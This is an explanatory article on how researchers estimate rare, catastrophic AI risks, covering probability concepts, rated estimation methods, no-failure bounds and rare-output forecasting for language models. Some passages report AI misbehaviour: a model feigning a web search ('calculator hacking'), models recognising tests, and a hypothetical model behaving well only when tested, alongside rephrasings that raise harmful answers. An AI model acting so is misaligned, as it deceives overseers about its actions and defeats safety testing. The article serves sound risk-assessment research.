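# How researchers assess low-probability, high-impact AI risks

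## What are these risks, and why is their probability hard to state?

Low-probability, high-impact AI risks are ways in which artificial intelligence could do catastrophic or irreversible harm. For example, a terrorist group might design a pandemic virus with an AI system's help, or an advanced system might escape human control. The label "low-probability" is partly a convention, because experts disagree widely about the chances and some put them high. Nothing of this kind has happened, so researchers can't estimate the probability by counting past cases, the way an insurer uses the number of houses that burned last year to price fire cover. They have developed other methods, from statistical extrapolation to panels of forecasters, but disagree about how reliable the resulting estimates are.

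A global catastrophe is an event that does severe harm worldwide. In their literature review, *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) note that the term has no single precise definition, so each study has to choose a severity threshold, the level of harm above which an event counts. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's future prospects.

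The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down, so "extinction" is a useful term only if it means premature extinction. Even then, it leaves out futures that look about as bad, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never returns, or a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove. Including these futures requires someone to judge which ones count as a severe loss, and Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that a definition based on lost value ties the field to one group's values. Because people can judge losses differently, two people could agree on every fact about the coming century and still state different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

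Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the possible harms from AI by cause. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do damage. In loss of control, an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, a fault Grey and Segerie call misalignment, and humans can no longer correct it. Gradual loss of human power can happen without misuse or a rogue system. As institutions hand more decisions to AI, people could lose the ability to steer their own societies.

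Several kinds of organisation study these harms. University centres, such as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and a few small independent institutes study them alongside nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasting organisations collect probabilities from experts and from people with good forecasting records. AI companies and government institutes test AI systems for dangerous abilities.

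### Two meanings of "probability"

"Probability" has a frequency sense and a subjective sense, and Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) begin their survey of estimation methods, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, by separating the two. In the frequency sense, a probability is how often something happens over many repetitions. To find it, a researcher picks a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases, and works out the base rate, which is how often the event occurred in that set. Geologists can do this for enormous volcanic eruptions, but only roughly. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that an eruption as large as Toba's, 74,000 years ago, happens once every 60,000 to 6 million years, a hundredfold range even though such eruptions leave physical traces.

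Choosing a reference class for human extinction is difficult. Infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of the known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, but that base rate is almost useless for humans, who live in nearly every environment on Earth and can study a disease and respond to it. Choosing a class for AI is even harder. It could be new technologies, industrial accidents, software failures, or encounters between a more capable species and a less capable one. Each choice gives a different rate, and researchers cannot tell from the data which is right. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins name three obstacles to a robust probability: some events are extremely rare, some are entirely new, and some would result from several trends acting together. An AI catastrophe would certainly be new, and it might well result from several trends too.

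In the remaining, subjective sense, a probability is how strongly a person believes that something will happen, given the evidence. The person starts with an initial degree of belief, called a prior, and adjusts it by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in. Beard and colleagues stress that anyone who offers such a probability must give reasons for it, which other people can then challenge.

But when evidence is scarce, an estimate depends mostly on the prior. Suppose one researcher starts at 1% and another at 20%, and both then see evidence that is twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. By Bayes' theorem, the odds double for each of them, so their estimates rise to about 2% and 33% and remain far apart. If the evidence were ten thousand times as likely in the world headed for catastrophe, both would end up above 99% and their priors would hardly matter. Evidence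 eventually accumulates like that in most of science, but it has not for unprecedented catastrophes.

### What an estimate has to fix

A figure such as "a 5% risk from AI" means little unless its author specifies the event, the period, the assumed conditions, and whose probability it is.

Sources differ most visibly in the event they consider. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets its threshold at 50 people dead or seriously injured, down from 100 in an earlier version of the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which reports on an expert panel called LEAP, uses one threshold for a "major harm event" and a far higher one for a global catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues,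 2026) uses a threshold between those two. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published AI papers about extinction.

| Severity threshold | Who uses it |
|---|---|
| More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | California Legislature |
| At least 50 deaths, or $100 billion in damage | Forecasting Research Institute, for a major harm event |
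| More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Saeri and colleagues |
| More than one in ten of the world's people dead within five years | Forecasting Research Institute, for a global catastrophe |
| Human extinction, or an equally bad outcome | Grace and colleagues |

The death toll in the bottom row is more than 100 million times that in the top row. A loss of $100 billion is paired with 50 deaths in one row and with a million deaths in the next, so a cyberattack that cost that much and killed nobody would be a "major harm event" for one group of forecasters and a catastrophe for the other. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors on their scale may not match, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Grey and Segerie also set the threshold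 for catastrophe at about 10% of the world's population, but they count people affected rather than people killed.

The period an estimate covers matters just as much. With no end date, the probability of human extinction is 100%, for the reason Greaves gives. A steady risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). There is little reason to expect the risk from AI to be steady while the technology is changing fast, so nobody can safely turn a five-year figure into a hundred-year one by arithmetic alone.

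Estimates also depend on the conditions they assume. Beard and colleagues generally assume "business as usual", in which people keep working to reduce risks about as hard as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect that this overstates future danger because it leaves out new technology and policy, though they add that economic growth can also make the world more fragile. Other researchers make their estimates explicitly conditional, for example on rapid AI progress by 2030. An estimate can even change the risk it describes. If governments respond to an alarming estimate by taking precautions, the risk falls, though the estimate may have been reasonable at the time.

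Finally, a subjective probability is a particular person's belief, and a group's probability depends on how researchers combine its members' answers. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%. Saeri and colleagues report means and describe their figures as summaries of "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the events happen, so that events given 10% occur about one time in ten. Nobody can check this directly for a catastrophe that has never occurred.

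Similar estimates can measure different risks. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six. A 2008 survey of specialists in global catastrophic risk gave 19% for human extinction before 2100. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins call the two estimates similar. The percentages are close, but Ord's estimate also covers outcomes short of extinction and runs a couple of decades past 2100. His figure for extinction alone by 2100 must therefore be below one in six, but his overall estimate isn't enough to calculate how far below.

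### Ten methods, rated

Beard and colleagues reviewed the literature to find out how people had produced such numbers. They collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and assessed ten methods, including a couple that nobody had yet applied to existential risk. In 2013, Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel had compared seven ways of estimating the risk of human extinction, some quite elaborate, and advised researchers to combine them. Beard and colleagues endorsed most of that advice but thought it described an ideal. They wanted to know what small research groups were doing and what they could realistically do better.

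Beard and colleagues rated each method on four criteria. Rigour is how well the method uses the limited evidence and takes in new evidence. Uncertainty is how well it handles and reports doubt, so a high rating is good. Accessibility is how easily a small, interdisciplinary team can apply it. Utility is how much the result helps with setting policy and explaining the risk to others. They did not rate accuracy, although Tonn and Stiefel had considered each method's accuracy in other contexts. The ratings are informal judgements on a four-point scale from Very Low to High, and an asterisk marks the ones Beard and colleagues felt less sure about.

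| Family | Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility | Hazards so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Analytical arguments | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low | Existential risk in general |
| Modelling | Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low | Volcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, space weather, particle physics, asteroids |
| Modelling | Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* | Nuclear war, AI |
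| Modelling | Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* | None |
| Modelling | Adapting large existing models | High | High | Very Low | High | Pandemics, climate, asteroids |
| Subjective | Individual opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low | Existential risk in general, climate, asteroids, nuclear war |
| Subjective | Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low | AI, nuclear war, existential risk in general |
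| Structured | Weighted aggregation | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low | None |
| Structured | Enhanced solicitation | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* | Pandemics, nuclear war, existential risk in general |
| Structured | Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low | Existential risk in general |

Analytical arguments use almost no evidence about any particular hazard. The best known is the doomsday argument. Richard Gott's version assumes that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in humanity's history, which gives a 2.5% chance that it falls in the last fortieth. If it does, the time remaining is less than one thirty-ninth of the time already past, or about 5,100 years for a species about 200,000 years old. The argument therefore gives humanity a 2.5% chance of ending within about 5,100 years. Fergus Simpson used another version and reached 20% for the next century alone.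 The method is easy to apply but barely constrains the answer. Beard and colleagues still consider it useful as a source of priors, which matter a great deal when there is little else to go on.

Modelling methods start from what people can observe. The simplest models extend a record of small events to large ones, or multiply the probabilities of steps that would have to happen in sequence. Even when the arithmetic is clear, estimates can differ widely. Two teams each estimated the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a wider biosecurity failure. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

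Fault trees trace a failure back to its causes through AND and OR gates, but they work poorly when the causes depend on one another. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables, handle such dependence by giving each variable a probability for every combination of states of the variables that lead to it. However, somebody has to supply all those probabilities. The highest-rated work in the table adapts a large existing model, such as a climate model, which is possible only where other scientists have already built one. The examples that Beard and colleagues found came from pandemics, climate and asteroids, and none concerned AI.

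Individual opinion can mean anything from a famous scientist's guess to a careful breakdown of the evidence. Tonn and Stiefel described several disciplined ways to form such a judgement. In one, evidential reasoning, the assessor states how far each piece of evidence counts for and against survival, and leaves the rest uncommitted. For example, a piece of evidence might count 30% for survival and 10% against, with 60% left open. Beard and colleagues found no good example of these techniques in the literature, and few signs that anyone offering a number had done calibration training, which takes a few hours.

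Surveys pool many opinions in the hope that individual errors will cancel out. This requires the errors to be independent, but people who attend the same conferences and read the same papers tend to make the same ones. Multiplying the medians of survey answers can also give a misleading result. Suppose three experts each estimate how likely superintelligence is and how likely it would then be to cause extinction. One answers 90% and 10%, another 50% and 50%, and the third 10% and 90%. Both medians are 50%, and multiplying them gives a 25% chance of extinction. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

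Structured methods are meant to improve on a plain average. Weighted aggregation gives more weight to people who did well on test questions, but no test question resembles human extinction closely enough to show who would be good at predicting it. Enhanced solicitation improves how experts are questioned. Its best-known form is the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Prediction markets reward traders for being right, but this incentive fails for extinction because no trader would be alive to collect the reward.

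Of the 66 sources in the survey, 45% relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Every source on AI was in that group, including one that used a fault tree. Beard and colleagues named AI as a prime candidate for structured elicitation instead of loose surveys, and the field has since moved that way. Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study on AI risks, the LEAP panel collects forecasts in repeated waves, and other researchers build risk models that draw on tests of AI systems. A Delphi figure is still an opinion, but its contributors have had to defend it to their peers.

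Beard and colleagues preferred that each team choose the method that suits its resources and purpose. They disagreed on this point with Tonn and Stiefel, who wanted a panel of experts to see the results of every method before giving an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues feared that this approach would obscure informative differences between methods and discourage small teams from doing the work at all.

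### Baum's reply

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), responded later in 2020 with GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. Baum praised the survey but argued that nobody can study the probability of an existential catastrophe separately from its severity. The probability is a product:

P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

Here P₁ is the probability that some initial event happens, such as a nuclear war, and P₂ is the probability that its severity then reaches the threshold. To estimate P₂, an analyst draws up a probability distribution over how bad the aftermath could be and takes the share at or above the threshold. As an invented example, a 10% chance of nuclear war and a 20% chance that civilisation would collapse after it multiply to give a 2% chance of existential catastrophe. Estimating P₁ requires expertise in politics and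 launch procedures, while estimating P₂ requires expertise in food supplies and how well survivors would cope.

Baum took the survey's threshold to be the collapse of civilisation, and observed that most of the studies in it never estimated the probability of collapse, so they had not quantified existential catastrophe in the survey's own sense. The criticism is fair, though Beard and colleagues had warned readers that they were covering only the likelihood of each threat and that its severity often remained to be determined. The formula is also hard to apply to AI, because a gradual loss of human power might have no initial event to which P₁ could be assigned, and nobody knows exactly where the threshold for an irreversible loss would lie.

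Baum also noticed from the ratings that methods that give better results are harder to use. The table shows this pattern except for weighted aggregation, which is hard to use and scores poorly. Because good analysis takes effort, Baum argued, researchers should put numbers on a risk only when the numbers could affect a decision. A measure that reduces a risk and has no downside, for example, is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. In Baum's experience, decision-makers often care more about what they can learn from the analysis than about the final figure.

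Beard, Rowe and Fox replied to Baum in *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020). They broadly agreed and accepted the trade-off between rigour and ease of use, but thought researchers were still far from the point where gaining one means losing the other. Their original survey had already listed easy improvements, such as explaining one's reasoning and stating confidence separately from the probability, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. They also noted that a term like "existential catastrophe" can carry a value judgement or be purely descriptive, an ambiguity that Baum's threshold leaves unresolved. They held that the appropriate kind of claim depends on context. A rough figure may work as a researcher's starting prior but be a poor basis for choosing between two policies.

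## Can data reveal the rate of something that has never happened?

Several of the methods that Beard and colleagues rated start from observations, the simplest being that nothing has gone wrong yet. A long run without failures is evidence against a high failure rate, and researchers can use the length of the run to calculate which rates are too high to be plausible. To estimate the rate itself, they have to assume something about how the events people have seen relate to the ones they haven't.

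### No failures in n trials

Suppose that every trial has the same chance p of failing and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% upper bound, a tester looks for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

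p ≈ 3/n

Any failure rate above 3/n would have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%.

If a chatbot passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends multiplying a language model's failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures in use. At 3 in 10,000, the expected number in a billion queries is 300,000. Testers would need three billion tests without a failure to lower that upper bound to one.

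The true rate may be far below this upper bound. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when a rate is well below 1/n, a sample of n will almost always contain no failures, so it cannot distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Bayesian methods can produce a single estimate from tests without a failure, but the estimate depends on the prior. After 10,000 such tests, a prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely gives an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 1 in 20,000.

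The simple bound also assumes that testers notice every failure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) dropped that assumption in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, when they looked for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations. They assumed that their audit would reliably catch a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. With about 700,000 responses, the lowest rate they could exclude was about 0.003%, or roughly 20/n instead of 3/n. A behaviour just under that rate would still appear almost 29,000 times in a billion responses.

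The bound is nearly useless for an AI catastrophe. Ten years without one would be compatible with a risk of up to 26% a year (using the exact formula, which is better than 3/n for so few trials). Even that figure depends on treating the ten years as repeats of the same trial, although the AI systems in use at the end of the decade would be very different from those at the start.

### From small events to large ones

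Sometimes the catastrophe is missing from the record but smaller events of the same kind are not. Wars, epidemics and terrorist attacks come in many sizes, and a researcher can fit a curve to the small and medium ones and extend it. The usual choice is a power law. If x₀ is the size at which the curve starts to fit, the probability that an event is at least as large as x is

P(X ≥ x) = (x₀ / x)^α

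The exponent α controls how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. An event M times larger is M^α times rarer, so the estimated rate of very large events is extremely sensitive to α. If attacks killing at least ten people happen once a year, then an attack killing at least ten million, a million times more, would be expected once every 10^(6α) years.

| Exponent α | How much rarer the larger attack is | Expected frequency |
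|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 times | Once in 1,000 years |
| 0.75 | About 32,000 times | Once in 32,000 years |
| 1 | 1 million times | Once in a million years |
| 1.5 | 1 billion times | Once in a billion years |

The researcher has to estimate α from the record, and the standard error is roughly α divided by the square root of the number of events. With 25 events and a best estimate of 0.75, the 95% range runs from about 0.45 to 1.05. Over that range, the attack goes from being 500 times rarer than the small ones to 2 million times rarer.

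This calculation still assumes a power law. Beard and colleagues found that Millett and Snyder-Beattie had used one for deaths from biological warfare and terrorism, while Bagus had used an exponential distribution for deaths from influenza pandemics. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance, one twice as large has a 1 in 2,000 chance under a power law with an exponent of 1, but a 1 in a million chance under an exponential. A short record of small events may fit both curves about equally well. When Love compared his estimate for extreme geomagnetic storms with an earlier one by Riley, he could conclude only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

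The process that produces the events can also change. David Manheim has argued that global travel, megacities and factory farming may make severe pandemics more likely than the historical record implies. The use of AI to design a pathogen for an attack would be another such change, and no curve fitted to earlier attacks could account for it.

### One model, two answers

When there are no smaller events to extrapolate from, researchers can multiply the probabilities of the successive steps that lead to an event. Two teams did this for influenza laboratories, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. Lipsitch and Inglesby made the higher estimate, for experiments on flu viruses that pass between ferrets through the air, and concluded that the work was too risky to do. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus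 MC in Rotterdam, disputed their figures for both infections and onward transmission. Citing the precautions in his own laboratory, he put the chance of an infection at one in ten million per worker per year. With ten workers, that made one in a million per year for the laboratory, as Klotz (2015) recounted in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*.

Lipsitch and Inglesby took from the literature a range of 5% to 60% for the chance that an infection that had reached the community would become a pandemic. That range spans only a factor of twelve, so it explains little of the disagreement. The larger dispute was over whether to judge the laboratory by the record of laboratories in general or by its own precautions. Fouchier rightly noted that safety standards have risen, which makes old accident records too pessimistic, but nobody could verify his figure from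 experience. By the 3/n rule, showing that the infection rate is below one in a million per laboratory-year would take three million laboratory-years without an infection.

The choice of probability greatly affects the expected death toll. In an intermediate calculation, Klotz gave a 0.03% chance of an infection in the community and a 10% chance that it would then become a pandemic, for a combined probability of 3 in 100,000. For a pandemic that kills 140 million people, which Klotz also considered, the expected toll is 4,200 deaths at that probability and practically zero at a probability ten million times lower.

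### Rare outputs of language models

AI developers have an advantage over people who study pandemics because they can run their systems millions of times. This lets them measure how often a system produces a harmful output, such as instructions for making a poison, though such an output is only one step towards a catastrophe.

Wu and Hilton's 2024 work at the Alignment Research Center is an early example. They used language models small enough that they could check their estimates. A language model reads a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every possible next token. The models in this study then output the token with the highest score. Wu and Hilton picked a target token and tried to estimate what fraction of random inputs would make the model output it. To learn the true fractions, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each of eight types,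 and kept targets that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. They then allowed each estimation method the equivalent of only 65,536 runs. Plain sampling would nearly always find nothing with that budget, and the 3/n bound would be about 1 in 22,000, which is higher than any of the true rates.

In one family of methods, importance sampling, testers deliberately oversample the rare inputs that trigger an output, then correct the estimate for the oversampling. They replace the original input distribution, p, with an altered one, q, in which the target output is common. Each input x that triggers the output then counts with the weight p(x)/q(x). For example, if 10% of the inputs drawn from q trigger the output, and each of those inputs is a million times more common under q than under p, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.000001, or one in ten million.

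The other family, activation extrapolation, does not need to find any hits. In its better version, the tester records the model's internal activity just before it scores the tokens and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. The tester then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and calculates the share that would give the target. The method's weakness is that it treats the two parts as independent, although uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

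Both families of methods beat plain sampling, and importance sampling beat extrapolation. Wu and Hilton were still interested in extrapolation because searching for an input that produces the rare output is sometimes hopeless. For example, if a model output a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gave a chosen hash, but anyone could estimate that hash's probability by treating the hashes as random.

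Wu and Hilton's ranking depended on a correction that would not be available in practice. The methods often gave estimates of zero, for which the error measure was undefined, so Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, rescored the same benchmark with a measure that can handle zeros. Importance sampling frequently estimated zero for the rarest targets, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu also added a method that reaches a rare event through a series of likelier ones. For example, nine successive steps that each have a one-in-ten chance produce a one-in-a-billion event. The new method's estimates were less biased, and it usually scored best when over- and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were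 penalized much more, the recombination method scored better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor who worries more about missing a catastrophe than about a false alarm might therefore prefer the recombination method, even though it is less accurate.

Another follow-up, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), calculates the answer from the network's structure without sampling. So far this works for simple networks with random, untrained weights, which are very different from a commercial chatbot.

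Single tokens are also very different from real harms. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied whole answers from five openly available models that their developers had trained to be safe. They sent each model 313 harmful requests, 10,000 times each. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose with some randomness, as chatbots usually do, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over the 10,000 attempts. Testing each request only once would miss nearly all of these cases.

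Asking 10,000 times takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers, sampled from that version, and reweighted the results. This method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires both an automated judge that can recognise a harmful answer and access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

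### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), a team mostly at Anthropic, addressed a different problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They used a small test to predict how bad the worst query will be once a model has many more users. They based the forecast on each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query produces the harmful behaviour on any one attempt. A query that fails to produce the behaviour in a test might have an elicitation probability of one in a million or one in three, and the forecast uses that difference.

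The forecast works as follows. The tester measures the elicitation probability p of every test query and converts it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. The tester then takes the ten highest scores and, for each, estimates S, the fraction of all queries that would score higher. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line at the top end:

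ln S = aψ + b

After fitting a and b, the tester sets S to 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and solves for the worst query's score, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. The tester then converts that score to the query's elicitation probability using p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the logarithm of p by the same proportion. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, it will be about −2.7 for 10,000 queries and −1.8 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. An attacker could make practical use of a query that works about once in 60 attempts, even though the worst query in the test worked only once in 10,000.

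Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for forecasting the worst query, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the true value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

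Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence as a stand-in for a harmful answer, because calculating it takes little computation. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts. None of their forecasts covered more than a thousand times as many queries as the test set. They expected the method to extend to billions of queries but lacked the resources to check.

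Later work gives reason for caution. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The behaviour being forecast was starting a reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, which they picked to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about sixtyfold too low for the worst of another 2,050.

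Schwarzer and Niekum traced the errors to several causes. Random noise in the top few scores tends to push the forecast up, which is the safer direction. If the tail of the scores curves instead of following a straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. The most worrying cause is a rare kind of input missing from the test set, because it always pushes the forecast down. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably include no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in use will include about a hundred.

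No formula can fix this if the common inputs carry little information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the models, using the forecast's error as a training signal to bring each model's worst cases closer to the line. In a game where a small language model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error about sixtyfold. A gentler version reduced it about threefold on the toxic prompts. However, this training can make a model more predictable by making it worse. When they trained without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

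### When inputs in use differ from inputs in tests

Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and the 3/n bound depends on the same assumption. A model's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates on each kind of input, weighted by that kind's share of the traffic, so it can change when the mix of inputs changes, even if the model stays the same.

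Suppose one kind of prompt makes a chatbot fail half the time but accounts for one in ten million test inputs. The overall failure rate is then one in 20 million, and 10,000 tests will almost certainly find nothing. Now suppose somebody posts the trick online and its share of inputs rises to one in 1,000. The failure rate becomes one in 2,000, which is above the 3-in-10,000 bound that the tests seemed to establish. The tester calculated the bound correctly, but it applied only to the earlier mix of inputs.

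Rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer, even when the rewording isn't meant to trick the model. Angell and colleagues had another AI model, Grok-3, rephrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each. For one request about humiliating people, rephrasing raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in 200 billion to about one in 700. They then used 30% of the rephrased requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and predicted it well. But they divided the requests at random, so versions of the same request would usually have landed in both groups, which makes the task easier than predicting what people will ask next year.

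In their password game, Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately drew the test prompts from only the mildest family of attacks and the later prompts from the others. This mismatch raised the squared forecast error from about 3 to 14. They also proved that two input distributions can be arbitrarily similar by standard measures and still have very different worst cases, if the number of uses is large enough. A developer therefore can't justify a forecast about rare failures just by showing that the test inputs look like real ones on average.

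The best remedy so far is to test new models on real user conversations. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. After release, they compared the predicted rates with the real ones. Across 60 comparisons, predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software environments, which engineers can reduce, rather than from changes in what users asked.

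Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation did no better on average than a naive forecast that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. It was more useful where rates had changed by at least half, beating the naive forecast in 8 of 11 cases. The method is still limited to fairly common failures, because a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

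Data from real traffic also goes out of date. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) documents steady shifts over time in the topics, vocabulary and grammar of text, and treats evaluation as a forecast from a time series. Accounting for the dates of test data led to better choices of which model to deploy. This approach can follow gradual drift, but it can't forecast the entirely new uses that a more capable model attracts, because there is no past data on them.

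A final difference arises when a model can recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of conversations from every group of traditional tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. Wu and Hilton had raised the extreme case of a model that checks for signs of being tested and behaves well only when it finds them. However many tests such a model passed, the results would provide almost no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

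### Near misses

An elicitation probability is in effect a measured near miss, since it shows how close a query came to causing harm. Gordon Woo has argued for using near misses to study disasters generally. Beard and colleagues illustrate the idea with asteroids. If asteroids of a certain size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year, there is a 67% chance that a century of records will contain no impact. In that case, an analyst who counts only impacts will put the rate too low.

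Asteroids that passed close by can correct the estimate, even when the impacts alone give no information about the rate. A circle centered on the Earth with ten times its radius has a hundred times the area of the planet's cross-section, so about one in a hundred of the asteroids that cross it should hit the planet if gravity is ignored. If 40 crossed it in a century, the analyst would expect 0.4 impacts per century, or 0.004 a year.

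This works because geometry supplies the ratio of misses to hits. Woo also cites near misses in shipping, aviation and terrorism, and other researchers have used them to study nuclear war, but the ratio is much harder to find in these fields. Martin Hellman estimated the chance that a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four successive events, but the later events have never occurred. A false alarm that an officer catches in time is evidence both that the system produces false alarms and that officers catch them. Analysts can't convert the incident into a probability unless they can tell how much luck was involved. Near misses involving AI would pose the same difficulty, except in settings like that of Jones and colleagues, where researchers can repeat the incident thousands of times and count the outcomes.

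### The anthropic shadow

History may also mislead because only survivors can read it. Humanity has existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries, without going extinct. By the 3/n rule, the natural risk of extinction should be below about 0.15% per century. But if humanity had gone extinct, nobody would be here to observe it. *Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gave its name to the part of the past in which a catastrophe would have left no observers. On this view, risk estimates based on the historical record will tend to be too low, much as an investor would overrate fund managers by looking only at funds that are still open. Beard and colleagues note that Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for the effect when they estimated the danger from particle physics experiments, but that most estimates ignore it.

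In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the claim of bias. Thomas accepts that there are catastrophes people could not discover in their past, but denies that this distorts estimates the way survivorship bias does.

Suppose a Bayesian starts out thinking it equally likely that the risk of extinction is 0.01% or 0.1% per century. Humanity would have an 82% chance of surviving 2,000 centuries under the lower risk and a 14% chance under the higher one. If survival counts as evidence, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to about 14%. Defenders of the anthropic shadow reply that anyone who examines the record is bound to find that humanity survived, so the finding is certain under both hypotheses and their probabilities should stay at 50%.

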